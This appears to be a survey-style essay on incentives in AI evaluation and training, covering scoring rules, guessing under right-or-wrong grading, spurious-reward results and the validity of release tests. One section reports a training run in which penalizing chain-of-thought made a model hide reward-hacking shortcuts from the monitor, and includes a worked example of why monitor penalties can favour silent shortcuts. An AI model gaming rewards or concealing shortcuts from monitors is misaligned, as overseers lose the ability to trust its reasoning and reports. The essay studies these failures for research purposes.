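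Suppose the expert believes that action one would succeed with probability 0.6 and action two with probability 0.1. The user pays the expert by the Brier score of the forecast for whichever action the user takes. If the expert is honest, the user takes action one, and the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the expert reports only 0.05 for action one but is honest about action two, the user takes action two, and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The lie cuts the expert's penalty by more than half and the user's chance of success from 60% to 10%. The logarithmic score has the same fault, with an expected penalty of 0.67 for honesty and 0.33 for the lie.

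Checking the expert's record wouldn't expose the false forecasts, because they all concern actions that nobody took. The forecasts for action two are honest, so over many such decisions the actions rated at 10% succeed 10% of the time, and the expert looks perfectly calibrated.

When a predictor chooses which dataset gets a full training run, developers see the full-scale result only for that dataset. If the predictor is a fixed formula, this only leaves its record incomplete. But if developers select predictors by their error on the runs that actually happen, they will tend to favour predictors that recommend datasets with predictable results.

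### Keeping the advice honest

Let $p_a$ be the expert's true belief about action $a$, $q_a$ the reported probability, and $D_a(q)$ the probability that the user takes action $a$ after seeing all the reports $q$. The expert's expected penalty is

$$\sum_a D_a(q)\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_a}\left[S(q_a, y)\right].$$

A scoring rule $S$ is proper relative to the decision rule $D$ if the honest report $q = p$ minimizes this sum whatever the expert believes. Ordinary properness concerns only the expectation inside the sum, for a fixed action, but here the expert's report can also change the weights $D_a(q)$. Chen and Kash studied such rules in 2011. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) includes them in a general theory of truthful reporting.

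Suppose the user always takes the action with the highest forecast, and let $G(p)$ be the expert's expected score, where higher is better, for an honest forecast about an action that succeeds with probability $p$. The scoring rule has to be proper in the ordinary sense, and $G$ must never fall as $p$ rises, since otherwise the expert can gain by steering the user to a worse action. The Brier score fails this second condition because its $G(p) = -p(1-p)$ falls from 0 to −0.25 as $p$ goes from 0 to 0.5. A symmetric rule, which treats success and failure as mirror images, has the same $G$ at 0.1 as at 0.9, so its $G$ can't keep rising. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule has good incentives in this setting, and they characterized the differentiable rules that do.

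One simple repair is to add a point for success:

$$R(q,y) = y - (q-y)^2.$$

An honest expert now expects $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which always rises with $p$. In the example, the expert expects 0.36 for being honest and 0.01 for talking down action one. However, the reward no longer measures accuracy alone. An expert who has to choose between two poor actions earns little, however good the forecasts are. The expert also has no reason to be exact about the action the user doesn't take, as long as the forecast for that action stays below the other one. Extra points for predicting something else about the outcome, such as when it will happen, could bring back the original problem by making easily predicted actions attractive again.

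Another remedy keeps the ordinary scoring rule but changes how the user decides. The user takes every action with some positive probability and divides the expert's penalty by the probability of the action taken. The weights $D_a(q)$ then cancel, so the expert's expected penalty is the sum of the separate expected penalties for all the actions. As *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains, forecasters expect the same payoff as from taking part in a separate proper market for each action. If the user takes the better-rated action 95% of the time, an honest expert in the example expects a penalty of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, while an expert who tells the lie expects 0.54 + 0.09 = 0.63.

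This remedy requires the user to sometimes take an action that looks worse, which *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) identifies as the remedy's main inefficiency. In the example, the user takes action two in one decision out of 20, which lowers the chance of success only from 60% to 57.5%. But the penalty is multiplied by 20 in those cases, so the expert's pay becomes very erratic. Taking the worse action less often reduces the loss in success but makes the pay even more erratic. The user also has to take the worse action whenever it is selected, which is hard to justify if it could hurt someone.

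*Proxy Forecasting* instead proposes asking for forecasts of something the user will observe whichever action they take. A company choosing between two products might ask an expert how each will do in a customer survey, then run the survey for both. The expert's score then doesn't depend on the decision, so the company can always pick the product that looks best. However, this only helps if the survey results predict sales well enough to be worth forecasting.

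Competition between experts can also help, though not in every form. Othman and Sandholm found that when experts trade in a market whose prices determine the action, an agent can always gain by exaggerating. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead makes the experts' scores add up to zero and has the user take the action with the most favourable forecast from any expert. The paper proves that the user then takes the best action in every equilibrium. Suppose two experts share the beliefs in the example and one gives a falsely low forecast for action one. The other's honest forecast still leads the user to action one, and the liar's Brier penalty is 0.30 higher than the honest expert's. An expert no longer gains by steering the user to a predictable action, because the competitor can forecast that action just as easily. If both experts tell the same lie, both score zero, as they would if both were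 honest, so the guarantee depends on at least one noticing that it could gain by departing from the lie.

All of these calculations assume that the expert cares only about the score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who also have a stake in the decision, and describes payments that restore their incentive to report honestly.

### Right-or-wrong grading and guessing

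A language model can answer a question or decline to. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual way of grading answers encourages hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the base model to get at least 20% of such facts wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining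 earns none, so abstaining is never the best choice, however small $p$ is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point rubric, under which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty $k$ for each wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining if

$$p - (1-p)\,k > 0, \qquad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}.$$

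To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$, set $k/(1+k) = t$, which gives $k = t/(1-t)$. The penalty is 1 for $t = 0.5$, 3 for $t = 0.75$ and 9 for $t = 0.9$. (Kalai and colleagues give 2 for $t = 0.75$, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

This is the cost-induced score for a yes-or-no decision with threshold $t$, up to rescaling and a term that the choice can't affect. Right-or-wrong grading is the special case $t = 0$, which fits a user for whom a wrong answer is no worse than no answer. An invented 100-question test shows how the threshold affects the ranking of two models. Both know 60 of the answers, and on the other 40 a guess has a 25% chance of being right.

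| Confidence target | Penalty per wrong answer | Model that abstains when unsure | Model that always guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 60 | −200 |

Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the confidence target in the instructions for each question. A model that follows the instruction can then be best at every target, whereas if the target is unstated, which model is best depends on what the target happens to be. They also want this change made to established benchmarks, because a model that does well on a separate hallucination test would still fall behind on all the others.

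### How far the guessing argument goes

The proof concerns the best strategy for a test-taker. A benchmark run after training can't change the model's answers, so it affects behaviour only if developers use its results to choose between models or train with a similar reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) finds that training with right-or-wrong rewards often worsens a model's calibration and increases its wrong answers in other kinds of problems. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a figure from OpenAI in which GPT-4 is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. That is weaker evidence about grading, since the later training may have changed calibration for other reasons.

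The pressure to guess also varies between questions. If a model guesses randomly on a birthday question, only about 2% of groups of eight sampled answers will contain the right date. In the other groups, every answer gets 0, including any "I don't know", so these groups give GRPO no training signal. Training discourages abstention most clearly on questions where guesses succeed fairly often.

Right-or-wrong grading is correct for uses where a proof checker or a good set of tests will catch a bad answer before anyone relies on it. A failed attempt then wastes little more than computing time, and the developer wants the model to try. The same grading suits a chatbot that answers medical questions poorly. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty depends on the application and the users, and that their scheme treats all wrong answers as equally bad. They think an explicit threshold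 is useful even if it's somewhat arbitrary.

Errors by the grader move the threshold as well. A model that maximizes its score answers when the probability that the grader will *accept* its answer is above $t$. If the grader accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones, the model should answer when

$$p > \frac{t-f}{a-f}.$$

The language-model judge that Gupta and Joshi describe ($a = 0.838$, $f = 0.336$) would turn a stated target of 0.5 into an actual threshold of 0.33, and a target of 0.75 into one of 0.82. A developer could therefore announce a sensible penalty and still train a model to guess too often or too rarely.

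When the grader is a learned reward model, nobody writes the penalty down. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to this case. If a reward model favours confident, detailed answers over accurate ones, optimization will favour detailed fabrications.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* avoids choosing a threshold. The model gives an answer and a numerical confidence $q$, and the reward combines correctness with a Brier score as $y - (q-y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The same formula fixed the expert's incentives above, and it works here for the same reason, since the model chooses the answer whose correctness it forecasts. Under a Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. With the added point for correctness, the expected reward for honest confidence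 is $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, so the model does best by giving its most probable answer.

Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic one would give the model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. At $p = 0.6$, the expected reward for an honest report would be 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. The wrong answer would be the better choice unless the model's confidence was above about 65%. Both penalties are strictly proper for forecasts about a fixed answer, but only the Brier penalty avoids this incentive when the model picks the answer.

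The method improved accuracy and calibration in the paper's experiments. It also lets users choose a confidence threshold and ignore answers below it. This doesn't solve the benchmark problem, because a leaderboard that counts only right answers still gives no credit for the stated confidence. Kalai and colleagues also worry that stated probabilities can sound unnatural in conversation.

### A penalty on written reasoning

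Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can check this text for signs of misbehaviour, or have another model do so. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this form of oversight as promising but imperfect, says it may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally damaged this form of oversight. A penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task) was meant for the model's behaviour but was also applied to its written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less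 frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The penalty worked as intended on the reasoning, where talk of hacking fell by 61%. The solutions suggest that the model got worse, though someone who looked only at the reasoning might have concluded that it had improved. If the 26% rise in features associated with shortcuts means 26% more shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number taken silently rose from about 11 to 46, while the number the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. These figures are rough, because the features are not a count of shortcuts, but they show that the 61% fall is a poor guide even to how many shortcuts a reader of the reasoning could still find.

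Suppose a shortcut adds 0.5 to a model's reward, and a monitor subtracts 1 when it catches the shortcut. The monitor catches 90% of the shortcuts that the model discusses and 10% of those it doesn't. On average, taking a shortcut then lowers the reward by 0.4 if the model discusses it and raises the reward by 0.4 if it doesn't, so the penalty can favour taking shortcuts without discussing them.

| Behaviour | Average change in reward |
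|---|---|
| No shortcut | 0 |
| Shortcut discussed in the reasoning | 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 |
| Shortcut taken silently | 0.5 − 0.1 = +0.4 |

Training makes shortcuts that the model discusses rarer and silent ones more common. A penalty of 6 would make the expected reward for silent shortcuts negative too, at 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, if the monitor kept catching 10% of them. If training halves that rate, the expected reward is +0.2 again. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) makes this argument for agents that earn rewards for completing a mission and lose them when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. More training can make the model less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. The paper concludes that better monitors help but don't remove the incentive.

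Google has some evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the change. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The evidence comes from a small run outside any production model, and Google analysed it after the fact instead of designing it as an experiment. Dragan and Popa present the case as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

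The developer needs a measure of shortcuts that doesn't depend on the penalized text. Google could look for signs of hacking in the solutions themselves. Without that, it couldn't have told a drop in shortcuts from a drop in admissions. An end-to-end test that used the reasoning monitor as its final judge would have failed in the same way as a test of the penalty alone, because both would have relied on text that training had cleaned up.

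Leaving the reasoning out of the reward may not be enough to preserve it as evidence. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* argues that training can favour reasoning that rationalizes a violation even when the reward doesn't directly depend on the reasoning. The constant rate of mentions in Google's comparison run counts against a strong version of this claim, but can't show whether the reasoning was otherwise honest.

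OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Base models that predicted text better could do more without written reasoning, and reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over it. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Lower pretraining loss, the measure of success at that stage, can therefore make later monitoring less effective.

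Developers can also miss such a change because they have no test for it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, but nobody knew this when it came out because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on unreleased models and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

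## What an end-to-end result cannot show

If a pipeline does better after a developer replaces one stage, the new stage may have contributed little to the improvement. The training algorithm, the base model or the grading rule might have produced the same improvement with a useless stage in its place. Other stages can also make a good stage and a bad one look alike, as when PPO training produced policies with nearly the same score from quite different reward models. In the earlier notation, a high $F(a,c)$ is weak evidence about the stage $a$ until someone also measures $F(a_0,c)$, where $a_0$ is a replacement that carries no information.

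### Training on random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison for rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500. Rewarding answers that matched the key raised its score by 29.1 points, and rewarding answers by coin flip, regardless of their content, raised it by 21.4. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding any answer that put something in the required answer box raised it by 13.8.

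Random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points, which a developer testing a new reward would probably have called a success. Correct rewards produced a gain of 29.1 points, only 7.7 more, and that difference is what remains for the information in the correct rewards.

The result depended heavily on the base model. Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight more models, and the Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. Two published methods that train with very little or no labelled data also worked well on Qwen models and often failed on the others.

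The effect also depended on the test. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), random rewards raised the score by 10.2 percentage points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 exam, which appeared after the models' training data had been collected, rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Each exam has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is less than a question and a half.

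### Three explanations

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards strengthen habits the model already has. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Its accuracy was 60.9% on answers with code and 28% on the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Forcing the model to begin by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

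Their explanation for how a coin flip could strengthen a habit is clipping, a limit that GRPO places on each update. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its old one, and $A$ the advantage of the answer it belongs to. For each token, GRPO maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\big),$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. Random rewards push each token up as often as down, and these pushes cancel on average while $\rho$ is inside the range. Above 1.2, clipping removes the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones. Below 0.8, it does the opposite. A token with an old probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024, so clipping soon holds it back. A token at 0.85 would reach the limit at 1.02, which is impossible, so clipping never holds it back. Common tokens therefore tend to become more common.

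When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable improvement, although some runs still did well by chance. The use of code also explains only some of the gains. When they rewarded only answers without Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared, but the MATH-500 gain from wrong labels remained.

The second explanation is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the model's training data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions. Llama-3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

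The prompt partly explains how a model that had memorized the answers could start at only 49.4% accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, which wraps a question in conversation markers, sharply lowered the base model's accuracy. Much of the apparent gain from training only restored the accuracy the model already had without the template.

They then tested the contamination explanation on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards gave at most small and unstable gains, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. Contamination predicts this pattern, but the experiment also changed the training problems from ordinary mathematics to arithmetic, and the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. The habit explanation may fit the result too, if writing code that never runs doesn't help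 with long decimal calculations.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model. As training on incorrect rewards continued, the MATH-500 answers became more predictable to the model, but the full text of questions and answers became less predictable. Llama and OLMo showed no such split. Yan and colleagues traced the effect to a few middle layers and could raise or lower performance on the contaminated questions by scaling certain neurons there. However, they treated every question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, which partly assumes the conclusion. On LiveMathBench, accuracy rose slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They suggest that these gains came from the model learning to format its solutions.

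The third explanation is that strong models can tolerate random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) rejects both clipping and contamination as the main cause. In its runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it. The paper also calculates that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is less convincing than the runs because it ignores direction. The unclipped part averages zero under random rewards, so a much smaller correction that always points the same way could still matter over hundreds of steps.

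Chen and colleagues' own theory applies to a group of $G$ answers, of which $n$ are right. With correct rewards, the right answers would have a total advantage (before dividing by the standard deviation) of $n(G-n)/G$. With random rewards, all of this advantage is lost on average, so they carry no useful signal for any model. For a group of 16, the loss is 4 when 8 answers are right and 1.75 when either 2 or 14 are right, so the size of the loss can't explain why strong models do better than weak ones. Chen and colleagues add that in strong models less of the loss comes from rewarding wrong answers. This helps explain why their training is steadier, but not why their accuracy rises.

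Chen and colleagues support the theory with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned from a stronger reasoning model. When they trained it on random rewards without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, then fell sharply after training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains, although Shao and colleagues had found slow gains with that model. The Llama result shows that Qwen models aren't the only ones that can improve when trained on random rewards, but it can't rule out contamination, because Chen and colleagues report that both the Llama base model and its teacher were contaminated on MATH-500.

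### Two models, the same answers and the same rewards

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the model being trained from the effect of the answers it learns from. The experiment used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens later, after the training data had switched to a more selective mix. Each version wrote a set of answers, which received random rewards. Both versions then trained on both sets, with identical rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates. The test used synthetic arithmetic problems.

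| Answers written by | Model trained | Accuracy at the start | Average gain, in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from either set of answers, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain the gains, though Chen and colleagues' theory would require it to. Leaked test questions can't fully explain them either, since the problems were synthetic.

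However, most of the average gain in the second row comes from a single run, which gained 66.5 points and reached 80%. The other 15 runs gained only about 0.4 points each on average. The difference is more reliable with the later version's answers, because the later version still gained almost 12 points on average without its best run. The effect also appeared and disappeared as pretraining continued. Across twelve later versions of the model, the average change under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10.

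In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither case included a problem to solve, so the instruction must have prompted some useful behaviour that random rewards could strengthen. Mao and colleagues accept that this behaviour may be superficial, such as a more reliable way of producing answers the model could already reach.

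No single explanation fits all of these results. The evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 is strong, and contamination probably explains part of the original gain, but not the OLMo results. Clipping may contribute, but it seems unnecessary, since some runs improved without it. Nobody has measured how much of the original 21.4 points came from memory, coding habits, recovery from an unsuitable prompt, or chance. Shao and colleagues kept the clipping explanation when they revised their paper in February 2026, and added that such gains don't reflect a genuine improvement in capability.

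### Checking steps by checking answers

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Researchers have often tested these models with best-of-N, in which they combine each solution's step scores, select the highest-scoring solution and check its final answer against a key. This tests the reward model in a real use, but it checks only the final answer. A solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step, and a reward model that correctly rejects that solution may get a lower best-of-N score.

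*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of labelling the steps used to train process reward models. The usual automatic method samples eight continuations from each step and marks the step as correct if any of them reaches the right answer. This measures whether the policy can still succeed from that step, not whether the step is valid. The other two methods use labels from a language-model judge and from people.

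They tested the results with best-of-8 on seven sets of mathematics problems and with *ProcessBench* (2024), in which a model must find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a model can't score well by approving every solution.

| Reward model | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench score |
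|---|---|---|
| 7B, labels from continuations | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| 7B, labels from a model judge | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| 7B, labels from people | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| 7B, continuations and judge agree | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| 72B, continuations and judge agree | 69.3 | 78.3 |
| 72B, scores the whole answer only | 68.9 | 38.9 |

The first three models rank in opposite orders on the two tests, but their best-of-8 results are within one point of each other. Over two thirds of the gap between the first and third models comes from Minerva Math, a set of 272 problems on which they differ by about 13 questions.

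The last two rows are better evidence. A reward model that doesn't evaluate steps separately came within half a point of the best process reward model on best-of-8, but scored half as much on ProcessBench. A model can therefore do well on best-of-8 with little ability to find faulty steps. Zhang and colleagues also found that four public process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. Those models seem to have learned to evaluate answers rather than steps.

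The rule that combines the step scores also affects the comparison. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the scores in their main tests, but reward models trained on continuation labels did better with the last step's score alone. Those trained on labels from people or a judge did better with the product or the minimum. A low best-of-N result may therefore come from an unsuitable rule rather than from the reward model.

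Best-of-N is still the right test for a developer who only wants correct final answers, but not for a tutoring program that has to show students where they went wrong. Other step-level tests are broader than ProcessBench. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes PRMBench, which labels different types of error, and MR-Ben, which extends the task to seven fields including medicine and code. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) reports both ProcessBench and best-of-N results, with three models generating the solutions. It multiplies the step scores for some reward models and takes the minimum for others, following the paper that introduced each model. This gives each model its intended rule, but it also means the best-of-N results depend on the rules as well as the models.

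Neither test shows what happens when a policy trains on the step scores. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when the experimenters rephrased the trained policy's answers, so style accounted for much of the gain. In another, which used a process reward model to reward whole answers, a small policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71.1% to 31.2%.

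### Controls for finding the cause

The most useful control is a version of the stage that contains no information. Shao and colleagues recommend including random and format rewards as baselines in studies of new training rewards. For a data filter, the equivalent is a random sample of the same size, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues used. For best-of-N, the experimenter can take the most common sampled answer, which requires no reward model. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this vote scored 66.2, better than the first three models in the table. The control should be tuned in the same way as the real stage, and its checkpoint chosen by the same method. If the experimenter uses an answer key to pick the best checkpoint for only one of them, the difference between their scores includes the benefit of using the key.

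The starting score matters just as much, because a gain looks larger if the untrained model had a bad prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training. The grader needs checking too, because the way software extracts answers can shift mathematics scores by up to 10 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes a fallback in Qwen2.5-Math's evaluation code that searches the text for a letter if the answer extracted for a multiple-choice question isn't a letter. Such a fallback affects how much a policy can gain just by learning the expected format.

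Testing several base models helps most if they differ in the suspected cause. If that cause is a coding habit, OLMo-2-7B-SFT is a good second model because it wrote code in 98% of its answers, but only 21% of its answers with code were correct, compared with 40% of those without. A reward that improved both this model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B would be unlikely to work just by encouraging code. Improving two Qwen models of different sizes would be much weaker evidence of that.

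A new benchmark is most informative when nothing else in the comparison changes. The AIME comparison comes closer to this than the arithmetic experiment, because it tested the same trained models on both exams. But new exams have few questions, and gains could also shrink because the new exam is harder, so several new tests of known difficulty would be better than one.

Repeated runs show whether an effect is typical. The experimenter should report the average and the spread, because the best of 16 runs can look impressive even when most show no effect. Picking the best run by its test score also uses the answer key in an experiment meant to exclude it. Mao and colleagues' proof that random rewards carry no information about correctness holds only if runs are chosen independently of the key.

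Changing one stage at a time gives the clearest attribution, but it can miss effects that appear only when two stages change together. In Mao and colleagues' table, changing only the model raises the average gain by 3.9 points, and changing only the answers raises it by 2.3. Changing both raises it by 13.1. The extra 6.9 points appear only when both change, so there is no correct way to divide them between the two stages. Detecting this effect required running all four combinations. With ten stages and two options for each, a full set would take 1,024 combinations, so developers have to choose which stages to test together.

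## Evaluations that inform a release decision

Developers deciding whether to release a model need to know whether its test results justify letting people use it, not which stage of the pipeline made it better or worse. A test can measure something accurately without helping them decide this, so people disagree about whether a test can be good in itself or only for a particular use. Researchers in educational measurement have debated this for decades as a question about validity.

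### Two accounts of validity

Psychologists traditionally distinguished three kinds of validity. A test has content validity if its questions cover the subject, criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside measure such as later job performance, and construct validity if its scores reflect an abstract quality such as intelligence. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) objected that this scheme is fragmented and ignores the social consequences of using a score. He instead treated all of these, including the consequences, as parts of one broad concept of construct validity.

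Michael Kane later turned the idea into a procedure. As *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains, Kane holds that validity belongs to the interpretation or use of a score, so the test itself is neither valid nor invalid. Anyone who wants to use a score has to set out the assumptions that lead from the score to the conclusion and give the evidence for and against them. For example, a school that uses an arithmetic test to decide which pupils may take advanced physics assumes, among other things, that pupils with low scores would struggle in the course and that keeping them out does more good than harm. If either assumption is false, this use of the test isn't valid, even if the test measures arithmetic well.

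Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden reject this approach in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On their definition, the arithmetic test is valid for arithmetic, and the school's policy is a separate matter. In a related essay, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh separate three questions: what it means for a test to be valid, how anyone could find out whether it is, and when people should use the scores. They don't deny that the last question matters, so part of the dispute is about which questions the word "validity" should cover.

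The causal condition does matter in practice, though. Suppose every dangerous model so far has been large. Size then predicts danger, and a release rule based on size might work for a while. But size doesn't measure danger in Borsboom and colleagues' sense, because a developer could make a model more dangerous without making it larger, by training it on hazardous text. The rule would miss that model. A test whose scores respond to the danger itself is more likely to work on models unlike the earlier ones.

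The condition that the attribute exists is harder to meet. The harm a model can do depends on who uses it, with what tools and behind what safeguards, so "dangerousness" may not be an attribute of the model alone. A developer can avoid this problem by testing something narrower, such as knowledge of a subject, but then needs an argument of the kind Kane describes to connect that knowledge to harm. The weak isolation claim has a similar form, since it specifies in advance the pipelines in which a stage score is supposed to hold.

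### Validity in AI evaluation

AI researchers have taken up this literature in earnest since 2025, and they mostly side with Messick and Kane. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* applies Kane's procedure to machine-learning benchmarks and points out that more general conclusions require stronger assumptions, which need more evidence. The claim that one model answers a set of 500 questions better than another needs little support, whereas the claim that it is better at medicine needs a lot. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) shows one way to look for such support, by comparing a benchmark of exam-style cases with notes and decisions from real patient records. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that researchers state the intended decision before they interpret a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

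Few benchmarks come with this kind of support. In a review by Bean and colleagues, summarized in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of the benchmarks had no definition of what they were meant to measure or relied on a contested one, and slightly less than half came with no justification or evidence that they measured it. A benchmark that nobody has validated may still predict what a developer cares about, although the developer has no good reason to rely on it. *The Benchmark Trap* therefore goes too far when it concludes from these findings that many benchmarks are largely useless. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers make the problem worse by seldom publishing results for individual questions, which outsiders need to check what a total score reflects.

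Researchers can also look for evidence in the pattern of scores across tests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does this for 56 benchmarks, using convergent validity (scores should agree with those from other tests of the same ability) and discriminant validity (scores shouldn't agree with those from tests of unrelated abilities). This helps catch mislabelled benchmarks, but agreement between tests is weak evidence that any of them suits a given decision. For example, the reward-model benchmarks that Malik and colleagues compared agreed closely with each other, but all favoured some reward models that worked poorly in training.

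A release decision usually depends on what happens when people use the model, but evaluations often leave people out. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% covered technical performance, 30% covered human-centred evaluation and only 15% covered both.

### What a test is worth to a decision

If a developer knows the loss from each outcome, it can calculate the value of a test for a particular decision. Suppose that a new model is dangerous with probability 0.1, that releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100, and that holding back any model causes a loss of 5. Without a test, the expected loss is 10 from releasing the model and 5 from holding it back, so the developer should hold it back. With these losses, releasing is better only if the probability of danger is below 5/100, or 5%.

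Let $p$ be the probability of danger before the test, $s$ the share of dangerous models that the test catches and $c$ the share of safe models that it clears. If the developer holds back every model that the test flags and releases the rest, the expected cost is

$$5\,\big[ps + (1-p)(1-c)\big] + 100\,p(1-s).$$

The table compares two invented tests. The strict one catches more dangerous models, and the lenient one raises fewer false alarms.

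| | Strict test | Lenient test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models caught | 80% | 50% |
| Safe models cleared | 90% | 99% |
| Correct verdicts overall | 89% | 94.1% |
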